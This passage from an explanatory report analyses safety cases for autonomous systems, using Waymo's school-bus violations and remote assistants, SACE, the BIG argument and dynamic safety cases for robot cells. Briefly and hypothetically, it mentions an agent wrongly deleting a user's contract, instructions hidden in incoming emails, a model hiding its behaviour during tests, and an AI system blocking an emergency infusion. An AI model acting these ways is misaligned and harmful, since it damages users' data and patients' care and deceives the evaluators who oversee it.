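Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Waymo's cars meet 10,000 school buses with active signals. The software correctly waits for 9,890 of them and requests a remote assistant's help with 100. It misclassifies the other 10 with high confidence, and the cars drive past without requesting help. An engineer who assumed that the software would request help 1% of the time, and that assistants would be wrong 1% of the time, would expect one illegal pass. But if the assistants get a quarter of the bus questions wrong, the cars pass 35 buses illegally: 25 after a wrong answer and 10 that even perfect assistants could not prevent, because the software never requested help.

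The assistant is likely to do worse on hard questions because they see the scene through the same cameras as the software. If low sun or a passing truck hides the signals from one, it may hide them from the other. In Austin, three cars passed between the bus and the Waymo car, and strobing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so someone glancing at the video might have looked when the lights were blocked or dark. Investigators have not said whether the passing cars or the strobing contributed to the wrong answer. Waymo has since been testing with the school district's buses to learn more about their lighting patterns, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).

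Asking a second assistant would help less than it seems to, because both would be looking at the same video and would often make the same mistake. If each were wrong a quarter of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong only about 6 times in 100. Shared mistakes would raise that figure. Information from the bus would be more independent. Koopman suggests in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could keep its cars away from school buses by using the online apps that track the buses.

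The wording of the question was another problem, because "no" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that it was one with its signals off. Separate questions would have let the software compare each answer with its own detections and keep the automated vehicle where it was if they didn't match. The question also didn't mention stop arms, which are easier to see in a single frame than a flashing light.

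Overall accuracy also gives equal weight to a wrong "yes", which makes the car wait unnecessarily, and a wrong "no", which can send it past children crossing the road. Suppose 90 of every 100 questions about school buses concern parked buses with their lights off. An assistant who always answered "no" would be 90% accurate and would send the car past all ten active buses. Waymo would need to count wrong "no" answers separately to notice this.

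The cars may still be safer with assistants than without them. If the software alone would have driven past 50 of the 100 doubtful buses in the example, assistants who were wrong about 25 would halve that number. But in Austin, the car had already stopped in the right place when it contacted the assistant. A rule that it may pass a possible school bus only if the software and the assistant both classify the signals as off would probably have kept it there, but would also make more cars wait for buses that aren't loading.

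### When hundreds of cars need help at once

Making cars wait for a person can also cause trouble, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco three weeks earlier. Waymo (2026) described the event to California's utilities regulator. Its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. On 20 December 2025, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point. By about 5 pm the cars were sending far more requests than usual, and the assistants took longer to reply. Some cars sat at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service just before 6 pm.

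Between noon and 11 pm, the cars in the area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some of these had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, but emergency workers had to move two cars by hand.

A reliability estimate based on one car and one assistant would miss this problem, because all the cars share the same group of assistants. With 70 assistants and 3,000 cars, each assistant covers about 43 cars, which works if few of them need help at once. If all 43 sent a question that took 20 seconds to answer, the last car would wait more than 14 minutes for its answer. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to notify its cars when an area has lost power, so that they need help less often.

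The blackout also complicates Waymo's description of remote assistance as a helpful extra. The car can carry on without an answer to some questions, but for others it stays put until a person replies. A safety case has to distinguish the two kinds, because a slow reply to the second can leave a car blocking a junction.

### The recall and the violations that followed

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months before the remote assistant's wrong answer in January. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, one came out of a side street, stopped for a bus, and then drove around the front of it near children getting off. NHTSA opened a federal inquiry into such incidents that October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In one Austin case, a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road, according to a school district letter quoted by Michigan Public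 (2025).

Waymo traced the problem to a rule meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released an update that changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, after the update, cars that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly determine that they were blocking it and drive on to get out of its way. These cars were confident but wrong, like the 10 in the invented example that never asked for help.

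Waymo installed a fix on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and formally recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the district reported five incidents in November after Waymo had said its updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the cars would obey the law, and Waymo refused. After the wrong answer on 12 January, Waymo cars passed another bus on 14 January, on a route for children with special needs, and one more on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

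On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had counted happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA has not found that the fix failed, and it is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

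The fact that most incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against Waymo than it seems. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, while almost a year passed between then and the recall query. Waymo's cars were also driving more, from about two million miles a week in October 2025 to more than four million by February 2026. If NHTSA had counted 40 incidents before the fix and 60 after it, the rate would have fallen from about 2.2 to 0.3 per million miles. This calculation favors Waymo, because schools close for the summer and the agency may have stopped counting well before November. Without the real totals, outsiders cannot tell whether the cars improved.

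The fix also addressed only one cause. It stopped the software from prioritizing the bus's progress over staying still, but it would not correct an assistant who mistakenly says the signals are off. An engineer who marked the hazard "car passes a loading school bus" as resolved after the recall would have missed this second cause.

### Waymo's response and its safety record

When NHTSA opened the recall query, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). This is encouraging, but citations miss violations that nobody records. Austin's buses carry cameras to record them, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to see a violation. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case of the 2025 defect, and that case led to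 no citation.

The company's wider safety record is strong. Over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. None of the school bus incidents it reported in the recall involved a collision, and the company points out that its sensors could still detect people while the cars were passing. Human drivers also committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations the Austin district recorded in the school year.

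However, a low crash rate is weak evidence of how safely a car handles a rare situation with its own rules. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, but the update that introduced the defect came later, so those miles could not have revealed it. When the NTSB began investigating, Koopman raised the possibility that an update might have introduced the defect, and pointed out that this would undermine safety claims based on miles driven with older software.

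Koopman also estimates, very roughly, that Waymo's cars break school bus laws ten times as often as human drivers, while Waymo says its cars do better than humans. Settling this would require knowing how often each meets a school bus with its signals on. Waymo's safety chief has said that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026), but that figure may include buses with their signals off.

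One of Koopman's readers replied that it may be worth accepting cars that do worse in a few rare situations if they save lives overall. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the cars on the road, but the district had asked Waymo only to pause service around schools at certain hours. Such a pause would reduce the risk to children boarding buses and keep most of the benefit of the service, although people who couldn't get a Waymo might travel with a more dangerous human driver.

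### What "human error" leaves unexplained

School Bus Fleet's headline stated that the NTSB had determined that human error led to the violation, but the article correctly reports that the agency had not yet determined the probable cause. Other reports also got details wrong. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) states that the car stopped behind the bus, but the car was facing the bus from the other side of the road. The car's position affects what the assistant could have seen.

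The NTSB has established that the assistant gave a wrong answer and that the car then drove on. It has not yet explained why the assistant answered "No", or whether the software had detected the stop arms but disregarded them. Blaming the violation on the assistant's mistake alone could make the assistant another moral crumple zone, like the safety driver in Tempe.

It could also lead to the wrong remedy. Waymo's policy is to decertify assistants as soon as they make a mistake and retrain them before they return. This is sensible if the assistant was careless, but if the bus was hard to see or the question was confusing, the next assistant would face the same problem. That assistant might also hurry, since Waymo measures how long each answer takes.

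Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take one to two years, and the agency was still investigating in November 2026. The cameras on the bus recorded the vehicles that passed it, but investigators will need Waymo's logs to see what appeared on the assistant's screen in Michigan.

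## Safety cases that cover the whole work system

Researchers at the University of York have proposed ways to include people such as the remote assistant in Austin in the safety argument. The most detailed is SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), a method for building a safety case for a machine that makes its own decisions.

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, divide the work into eight stages:

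1. **Operating context:** define what the system does by itself, where, and among whom.
2. **Hazardous scenarios:** find the decisions that could lead to harm.
3. **Safe operating concept:** specify how the whole system must behave to prevent that harm.
4. **Safety requirements:** turn this behaviour into requirements for each part of the system.
5. **Design:** justify the design choices.
6. **Hazardous failures:** look for ways the design could cause harm even if it meets every requirement.
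7. **Operation out of context:** show that the system stays safe when it leaves the conditions it was designed for.
8. **Verification:** test the system, simulate it or prove properties of it mathematically.

Each stage comes with a template in Goal Structuring Notation, which developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. They go back to earlier stages when they discover something new. SACE adds to a company's existing safety process rather than replacing it.

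The context in the fenced robot's safety case limited the claim to operation inside the cell. SACE requires one claim about operation inside the defined conditions and another about operation outside them.

### Inside and outside the operating domain

The conditions go into an operational domain model, which lists the features of the environment that could affect safety. Choosing the level of detail is difficult. An office robot's model may need to distinguish glass walls from solid ones, because lidar can miss glass. The model for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for children and adults. But ten features with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, so the developers can't keep adding detail.

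A system can leave its domain without warning, for example when a flash flood covers the road, or drift out of it gradually. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow, and whose software can't detect when sleet has turned to snow.

Developers must therefore show that the system recognises the boundary of its domain as it approaches and crosses it in either direction. They check whether the system could recognise the boundary too early or too late, miss it, or detect one that isn't there. Sometimes the system can't measure a condition directly and has to rely on a related one. A car that can't measure rainfall intensity might treat the fastest wiper setting as its limit, provided the wipers reach that setting before the rain becomes too heavy for the car.

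The developers then choose a strategy for minimising risk outside the domain. A submersible that has sunk too deep can return to its domain by rising, but a car caught in a storm may have no way to return. Another option is to hand control to a person, but Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on this too readily. They cite research in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over, in which time a car at 30 mph would travel about 470 m. People also lose skills they rarely practise, and may override a machine that is behaving safely because they don't understand what it is doing.

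### Applying SACE to the school bus

Suppose an engineer uses SACE to support the claim that a driverless car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus's signals end. The domain model would have to include the flashing lights, the stop arms and other drivers who ignore them. The engineer would also describe how the car and the remote assistant share responsibility. Recording that the assistant decides whether the signals are active would bring that person into the safety case.

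For hazardous scenarios, SACE compares the real situation with what the software has registered, and then considers each possible decision. In the worked example, a robot's software registers an object as either present or absent. For a car that can ask for help, the engineer would need to add "unsure" and the assistant's possible answers:

| Bus's signals | Software's estimate | Assistant's answer | Car's action | Result |
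|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | Not asked | Waits | Safe |
| Active | Inactive | Not asked | Passes | Hazardous |
| Active | Unsure | "Yes" | Waits | Safe |
| Active | Unsure | "No" | Passes | Hazardous |
| Active | Unsure | None yet | Waits | Safe for the children |
| Inactive | Unsure | "Yes" | Waits | May block traffic |

SACE defines a hazardous scenario by the real situation and the machine's decision, so a mistaken estimate is only one possible cause. The software defect behind Waymo's 2025 recall and the assistant's wrong answer would therefore count as causes of the same hazard, and the engineer would have to deal with both to resolve it.

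Analysts might also have caught the problem at the stage on hazardous failures, which prompts them with guidewords. One of these, "erroneous but credible", describes a wrong "No" well. If they applied it to the assistant's answer, they would probably ask whether the car should compare that answer with its own detection of the stop arms. But Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the guidewords with perception software, so a team could work through the examples without considering the assistant.

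The stage on leaving the domain would probably have helped little, because the car was on an ordinary street in clear daylight and its software kept control throughout. Most of SACE's advice about human operators is in this stage and concerns people who take over control, whereas the assistant in Austin only answered a question. This advice and the advice to define how people and the system share responsibility are both in notes, which SACE uses for explanation. Only statements with "shall" are requirements, so an engineer could meet every requirement and still assume that assistants answer correctly.

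For verification, the engineer could show assistants recordings of active school buses, including some with the signals partly hidden, and count the wrong answers. If assistants were wrong a quarter of the time, ten questions would have about a 94% chance of revealing at least one mistake. Showing with 95% confidence that they were wrong less than 1% of the time would take about 300 questions without a mistake, or under two hours at 20 seconds each. SACE doesn't specify how many tests are enough, and McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is imprecise about how much evidence a safety case needs.

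SACE has two other limits. It covers one autonomous system at a time, so its users could easily miss the shortage of assistants when hundreds of cars need help at once. It also covers only work done before deployment, but the software defect behind the 2025 recall arrived in an update to cars already on the road.

### The BIG argument

SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given and leaves ethics and law to other guidance. The BIG (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) argument puts SACE inside a larger structure. It is balanced because it weighs safety against concerns such as privacy and fairness, integrated because it connects ethical, social and technical claims so that a reader can trace one to another, and grounded because it builds on established safety practice.

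Habli and colleagues divide the case into four arguments:

| Argument | What its author has to show |
|---|---|
| AI ethics | The benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's freedom are fairly distributed |
| AI system safety | The complete system, including its human operators, is safe where people use it |
| Purpose-specific model | A model trained for one job meets the safety requirements for that job |
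| General-purpose model | A model with many possible uses doesn't have dangerous capabilities, or has adequate controls on them |

The ethics argument is at the top, and one or more system arguments support it. Each system argument rests on arguments about the models inside the system. SACE provides the basis for the system argument, and a companion method called AMLAS provides the basis for arguments about purpose-specific models.

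One example is a model that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm the patient. Researchers compared the model's recommendations with what clinicians had done in the same 2,160 cases. Clinicians had made a large change in 3% of cases, while the model recommended a large change in 35%. When the researchers gave the model information about the size of each change and penalised large changes during training, the model's figure fell to 8%.

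This shows how a concern from the ward can change the way engineers train a model. It doesn't show that 8% is acceptable, since that is still almost three times the clinicians' rate. The authors would have to decide that in the system and ethics arguments, by considering whether doctors notice a dangerous recommendation and whether the benefits to patients justify the remaining risk.

The ethics argument would also cover whether the Austin children benefit from the taxis, a question SACE leaves out. It rules out arrangements in which some people bear risk without any benefit. Children at a bus stop gain nothing directly from an empty taxi driving past. Waymo could reply that the children benefit if its cars replace more dangerous drivers, but it would then need evidence about the streets around schools, not just its average crash rate.

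Habli and colleagues illustrate the parts of their argument with different systems, including a robot that helps people dress and a satellite that detects wildfires. None of these examples covers all four arguments, so it remains unclear how much work a complete case would take or whether an assessor could follow it. They themselves call for case studies of real systems.

### A model's safety case and an agent's

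Separating the general-purpose model from the system that uses it is especially important for software agents, which use such models to carry out tasks in people's files and accounts. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls work on the model "upstream" safety and work on its use "downstream" safety. Upstream work typically tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, launch a cyber-attack or evade human control. Downstream work begins with a particular use and the people it could harm.

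Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a general-purpose model that anyone with an account can use, based on the claim that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. As an illustration, they set the threshold for unacceptable risk at a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This claim becomes harder to defend as models improve, and developers then have to argue that their safeguards work.

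Even a sound argument of this kind covers almost none of the harm an agent could do in someone's email. Suppose a company gives an agent access to a customer's messages and files, and the customer asks it to clear out old invoices. The agent deletes the only copy of a contract that has "invoice" in its title. The harm is real but far below the catastrophic threshold, so the model's safety case can be entirely correct and still not cover it.

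The agent's own safety case would have to cover what it can open, change and send, whether the customer can undo its actions, and how it handles instructions hidden in incoming emails. It would also have to cover the customer, who may approve a long list of deletions without reading it. If the agent deletes 200 files a week and one deletion in 1,000 is wrong, it makes a mistake about every five weeks. A trash folder that keeps files for 30 days would make most of these mistakes harmless only if the customer notices them in time.

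Restricting the agent's permissions can provide some of the protection that the fence provided around the robot arm. An agent with no permission to delete files can't delete the wrong one, however badly the model performs. But if it can still read private files and send email, it could reveal the files' contents to a stranger. Each new permission needs its own safety argument, as each new tool did for the robot arm.

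McDermid, Jia and Habli doubt that it is practical for a model's developer to write a single safety case in advance that covers every use, based on their experience with much simpler products. One of them advised on an electric car motor that carmakers could install in several arrangements, such as one at each front wheel and one on the rear axle. Analysing all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

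The model's safety case is still necessary, because some faults matter in every use. If a model hides its behaviour during tests, the company's tests of its email agent may also be misleading. Using one agent to check another offers little protection if both use the same model and make the same mistakes. Safety engineers call such shared failures common mode failures, and also look for them in aircraft and power stations.

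Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, raise the further problem that a company building an agent often rents the model from another firm, which may update it without notice. The agent's behaviour also depends on its prompts, the tools it can use and the documents it retrieves, so the company may have tested a combination that no longer exists. They conclude that traditional safety cases, which rely on clear boundaries and stable designs, are not enough on their own for such systems. But they accept that traditional cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual change, so the difference is partly that AI systems change faster and the company has less control over the changes. A company could reduce this difference by paying for a fixed version of the model, if the supplier offers one.

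### Starting from the work

SACE and the BIG argument both include people, but they start with the machine or the model. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) want developers to start with the work people already do. They reviewed 22 projects from York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, in fields from healthcare to quarrying, and found that only one had used a method to study the wider work system.

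That project, ASSIST, examined how the Welsh Ambulance Service might use an AI system already tested in Copenhagen. The researchers observed and interviewed people and organised their findings under six headings: people, tasks, tools and technology, organisation, the physical environment and the external environment. They also drew a "people map" of everyone the system would affect.

Habli and colleagues give an example from intensive care that shows why it is useful for a safety case to cover the whole work system. Under the official procedure, nurses need a written prescription before they give a drug by infusion. In an emergency, a doctor may tell them to start and write the prescription later. An AI system designed around the official procedure could block the infusion until the prescription appeared. The delay could harm the patient, even though the AI system and the nurse were both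 doing what the designers expected.

The same approach would probably have been more useful than SACE for understanding the Austin assistant's mistake. Researchers watching assistants at work could have seen how they interpreted the question, how much of the video they watched before answering, and whether knowing that Waymo timed their answers made them hurry. An engineer who studies only the car is unlikely to discover these things.

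Preston and colleagues also found that developers use "human-centred" loosely. One team applied the term to a neural network that predicts how a driver will take over from an automated car. The team had involved users in evaluating the network but had not studied how it would fit into the wider system. An assessor should therefore ask what a company learned from observing the work and what it changed as a result.

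Preston and colleagues have not yet written the assurance framework they recommend. They reviewed projects from a single programme and judged in hindsight, without a comparison, that many would have benefited from studying the work system. Such studies also have no obvious stopping point, and the work may change once the machine is introduced. But watching assistants answer questions for a few days would cost far less than a recall.

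### Whether existing methods are enough

McDermid and colleagues argue that established safety engineering still applies to autonomous systems. Engineers still need to look for single faults that could cause an accident, for example, but they need additional methods for machine learning and for decisions that people used to make. The school bus example partly supports this view, because engineers can find the problem by adding a column for the assistant's answer to a familiar kind of hazard analysis.

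Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, has a more basic objection to using safety cases to certify systems. A central concern in her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached. Someone writing a safety case starts with the claim that the system is safe, and may collect a thousand successful tests of a gate switch without checking whether workers tape it down. A regulator who reads the finished argument may then adopt the writer's way of thinking instead of challenging it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, agrees that avoiding this bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

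*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the 2006 Nimrod crash, as writing that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The review described a "culture of paper safety", according to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. People had worked on the document when they could have been looking for the dangers. Haddon-Cave advised using safety cases to manage risk, not to assume safety, which is a criticism of how people had used them and not necessarily of the idea itself.

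Defenders reply that confirmation bias isn't specific to safety cases. In a 2014 discussion on the System Safety mailing list, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias is such a problem, the engineers who approve civil aerospace designs don't suffer badly from it. A contributor to another thread on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias among assessors in either.

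These replies are reasonable, but they rest on personal experience, and people are poor at noticing their own biases. If assessors are equally biased under both systems, that shows only that safety cases are no worse than the alternative. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, reject some criticisms as based on the false assumption that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they consider the concern about confirmation bias credible.

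One practical response is to have a separate team argue against the safety case. The team could try to show that the car will pass a school bus that is loading children, and be rewarded for each convincing account of how that could happen. It would have good reason to investigate the remote assistant, whereas the people writing the safety case have an incentive to treat the assistant as one more safeguard.

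*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists other complaints about safety cases: a lack of guidance on building good arguments, a dependence on the culture of regulation, and difficulty in expressing uncertainty. Some researchers have tried to solve the last problem by calculating a numerical confidence level for a safety case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that these calculations are trustworthy. Their inventors usually demonstrate them on an example with a plausible answer instead of testing them in an experiment. A safety case that reports 97% confidence may therefore be no more reliable than one that describes the uncertainties in words.

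### Evidence that safety cases improve safety

There is little good evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as "poor". The main review of the subject relied on published literature and interviews, and accounts of successful projects are detailed anecdotes. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective. Their opinion is some evidence, since they see how the work changes decisions, but people who have spent months on a safety case may be inclined to think it was worthwhile.

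Serious accidents are too rare for a simple comparison of plants with and without safety cases. Suppose safety cases halve the rate of serious accidents, from one per 1,000 plant-years to one per 2,000. If a researcher follows 50 plants with safety cases and 50 without for ten years, there is about a 47% chance that neither group has a serious accident, and the study would then show no difference. Companies also keep many of their safety cases confidential, and few would agree to pay for two different approaches to the same system.

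Researchers have rarely measured the benefits of safety cases or of other safety activities. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins therefore think the useful question is when safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed compulsory standards. Writing a safety case takes money and expert time that a company could spend on more testing or a better sensor. Habli and colleagues recommend observing how engineers use safety cases and testing competing explanations of how these documents might help or harm.

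An experiment could test part of this without waiting for accidents. Researchers could hide a known flaw in a driverless car's design and ask three groups of assessors to find it. One group would get a safety case, another the same test results without the argument, and the third the safety case with instructions to prove the car unsafe. The study would need about 93 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between two groups if 50% of assessors found the flaw in one and 70% in the other. Recruiting nearly 280 qualified assessors would be difficult, and the result might not apply to a hospital robot or an email agent. But the experiment would test Leveson's objection directly and cost far less than following 100 plants for a decade.

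## Safety cases updated during operation

SACE covers only the work done before deployment, but a factory can move a doorway, or a supplier can update the software, a week after an assessor approves the safety case. A dynamic safety case links the argument to measurements from the working system, so engineers can find out within days or weeks that a claim no longer holds. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed the idea using an aviation example. Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* divides the work into four activities. Engineers identify the doubtful points in the argument, monitor something measurable related to each one, analyse what the results mean for the claims, and respond by changing the machine, the argument or both.

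Regulators already expected owners to keep their safety cases current. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney calls it unfair to criticise safety cases as something people get approved and then forget. Safety cases updated during operation add a direct link to data and the expectation that the argument will change. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2023), Denney, Menzies and Pai write that, under the traditional view, an argument that needs updating after the system enters service was invalid to begin with. They instead plan for software to reassess the risk while an aircraft is moving and for engineers to revise the safety case between journeys.

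### Measurements attached to claims

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator consists of a measurement taken in operation, a threshold, and the claim that the measurement tests. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that the claim is false if the measurement breaches its threshold, but can also be false without a breach.

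Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators count warning signs, such as a backup system switching on unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

Denney and Pai (2024) add in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* that an indicator needs a stated exposure, the number of hours or events that the count covers. Without one, a count can mislead, as in the dispute over whether Waymo's school bus fix had worked.

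Most of this work concerns aircraft and cars. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) note that practical applications are still scarce, and propose deriving indicators for collaborative robots from the robots' safety standards. They consider whether people can monitor, assess and update a claim. For a force-limited arm, this could mean that a sensor measures each contact, an engineer can tell what a high reading implies, and somebody can then change the limit. They also suggest using a digital twin, a simulated copy of the cell, to cover situations that have not yet occurred in the real one.

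*Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) offers some candidate measurements: the distance from the robot to parts of the worker's body, the robot's speed, and the direction the worker's head faces. Head direction is a useful clue to whether the worker has noticed the robot, although someone can face a robot without paying attention to it.

### How far a breach should lower confidence

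Denney and Pai use the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera and a neural network. If the network's estimate of the aircraft's position becomes unreliable, a safeguard should disconnect it. In the invented figures, the safeguard works in 24 of 32 test runs, or 75%. The operator then lets the aircraft drift further before the safeguard acts, and the safeguard fails in 4 of the next 10 runs by the original standard. Denney and Pai add the new results to the old ones, which gives 30 successes in 42 runs, or 71%.

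They put this figure and a higher estimate of how often the runway markings are hidden into a model of the whole system. The estimated chance of leaving the runway rises by 49% but stays within the same official risk category. When the operator also delays the emergency brakes, the estimated chance reaches 15 times its original value, although no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margin "practical drift". They insist that engineers keep counting failures by the original standard, because otherwise relaxing a safeguard would make its record look better.

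When the old record is long, adding a few new results to it barely changes the estimate. If the safeguard had worked in 2,400 of 3,200 test runs, four failures in ten new results would lower the estimate only from 75% to 74.95%. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) therefore uses a rule that raises confidence slowly while nothing goes wrong and lowers it at once after a breach. Herd and Heinemann tested the rule on simulated car software that detects traffic cones, counting a breach whenever the software missed at least half the cones in a frame.

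This is a sensible way to get people's attention, but the resulting number is harder to interpret as the probability that the claim is true. The indicator also relied on the simulation for the correct positions of the cones. On a real road, the car has no list of the cones it failed to detect, so the indicator would need another source of information.

### Workers who approach too fast

The robot arm in the earlier example moved at 1.0 m/s and began to stop when a person was 1.05 m away. That distance is enough only if the person approaches at no more than 1.6 m/s, which the safety case assumed. The invented figures below show how a factory could turn this assumption into an indicator.

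**Identify.** Before the cell opens, the factory films 10,000 approaches to the arm's planned position and finds ten faster than 1.6 m/s. The factory's engineer replaces the assumption that nobody approaches that fast with a claim that no more than one approach in 1,000 does. The engineer estimates that only one fast approach in 200 would coincide with the arm moving towards the person. With 200 approaches per shift, the arm would touch somebody about once every 1,000 shifts, and the factory has to justify accepting that.

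The monitor is a camera that counts fast approaches over periods of 25 shifts, or 5,000 approaches in total. The claim implies at most five fast approaches per period on average. Denney and colleagues use this expected number as the threshold, but even if the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the count would exceed five by chance in about 38% of periods. The engineer therefore allows up to nine, which cuts false alarms to about 3% of periods. But if the true rate doubled, the monitor would miss the increase in nearly half of all periods.

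The camera also has to measure speed accurately enough. If it can misplace a person by 5 cm at both the start and the end of a half-second measurement, the measured speed could be wrong by 0.2 m/s, and someone walking at 1.5 m/s could count as a fast approach.

The tenth fast approach comes in the thirteenth shift. The engineer has already approved a response to this, so the shift supervisor immediately slows the arm to 0.67 m/s without waiting for anyone to rewrite the safety case. At that speed, a distance of 1.05 m is enough even for a person jogging at 2.5 m/s. Slowing the arm is better here than an emergency stop, since stops created the most dangerous situations in the RECOLL cell.

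**Analyse.** The old and new records together contain 20 fast approaches out of 12,600, or 1.6 per 1,000. The new record alone gives 3.8 per 1,000. The recordings show that the rate is higher because the factory moved the time clock to a wall beside the cell, and eight of the ten fast approaches in the new record came just before a shift began. Because the old record reflects the previous layout, the engineer uses only the new one.

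**Revise the claim.** The new claim allows for approaches at up to 2.5 m/s, and the separation distance grows to match.

| | Before the breach | Immediate response | Revised safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's speed | 1.0 m/s | 0.67 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| Human speed allowed for | 1.6 m/s | 2.5 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| Separation distance | 1.05 m | 1.05 m | 1.41 m |

The engineer tests the new settings before the arm returns to full speed, and sets a new threshold for approaches above 2.5 m/s. The camera still counts approaches above 1.6 m/s, so that new records can be compared with old ones. The factory also moves the time clock, because people walking to it would otherwise keep entering the larger zone and stopping the arm.

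The factory could more easily revise the claim to allow up to four approaches in 1,000 to be faster than 1.6 m/s. The indicator would then stop reporting breaches, but the arm would touch somebody about once every 250 shifts instead of once every 1,000. If the factory wants to accept that risk, somebody should have to say so openly.

### Resetting a protective zone from observed positions

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of observation in two working factory cells, where a camera recorded where people went over several shifts. Software distinguished people working at the cell from people walking past, and replayed the recorded paths against several possible protective zones to count how often each zone would have stopped the robot.

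A smaller zone causes fewer stops, but the robot has to move more slowly or brake harder. In the earlier example, cutting the 1.05 m distance by 17% would mean slowing the arm from 1.0 to about 0.79 m/s. The software recommends the zone that loses the least production time overall. In one cell, it recommended reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells during the trial.

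The camera had no control over the robot. A safety engineer reviewed each proposal, and the existing laser scanner continued to protect the workers. This is a good arrangement for equipment without a safety rating, because a camera error could lead to a poor recommendation but could not by itself make the robot move when it should stop.

However, the study did not test the assumption about human speed. Every proposed zone had to satisfy the separation formula with people approaching at 1.6 m/s, and Bajrami and colleagues leave tracking actual approach speeds to future work. A factory could therefore use their method to shrink its zone without any evidence of how fast its workers approach.

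Bajrami and colleagues could recruit only two companies for the trial. Companies worried about data protection, and the two that took part were reluctant to change a safety arrangement that had already passed its tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues suggest choosing the zone during planning instead. That would avoid the second assessment, but there would be no working cell to observe, and they found that traffic differed noticeably even between similar cells.

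### What LeanSafeHRC proves

Protecting a person who is approaching now requires a runtime monitor, which checks the state of the cell continuously and intervenes. An indicator that counts events over 25 shifts can't do this. *LeanSafeHRC*, the monitor with machine-checked proofs, has a response for each of its four risk levels: continue, slow down, protective stop, and emergency stop.

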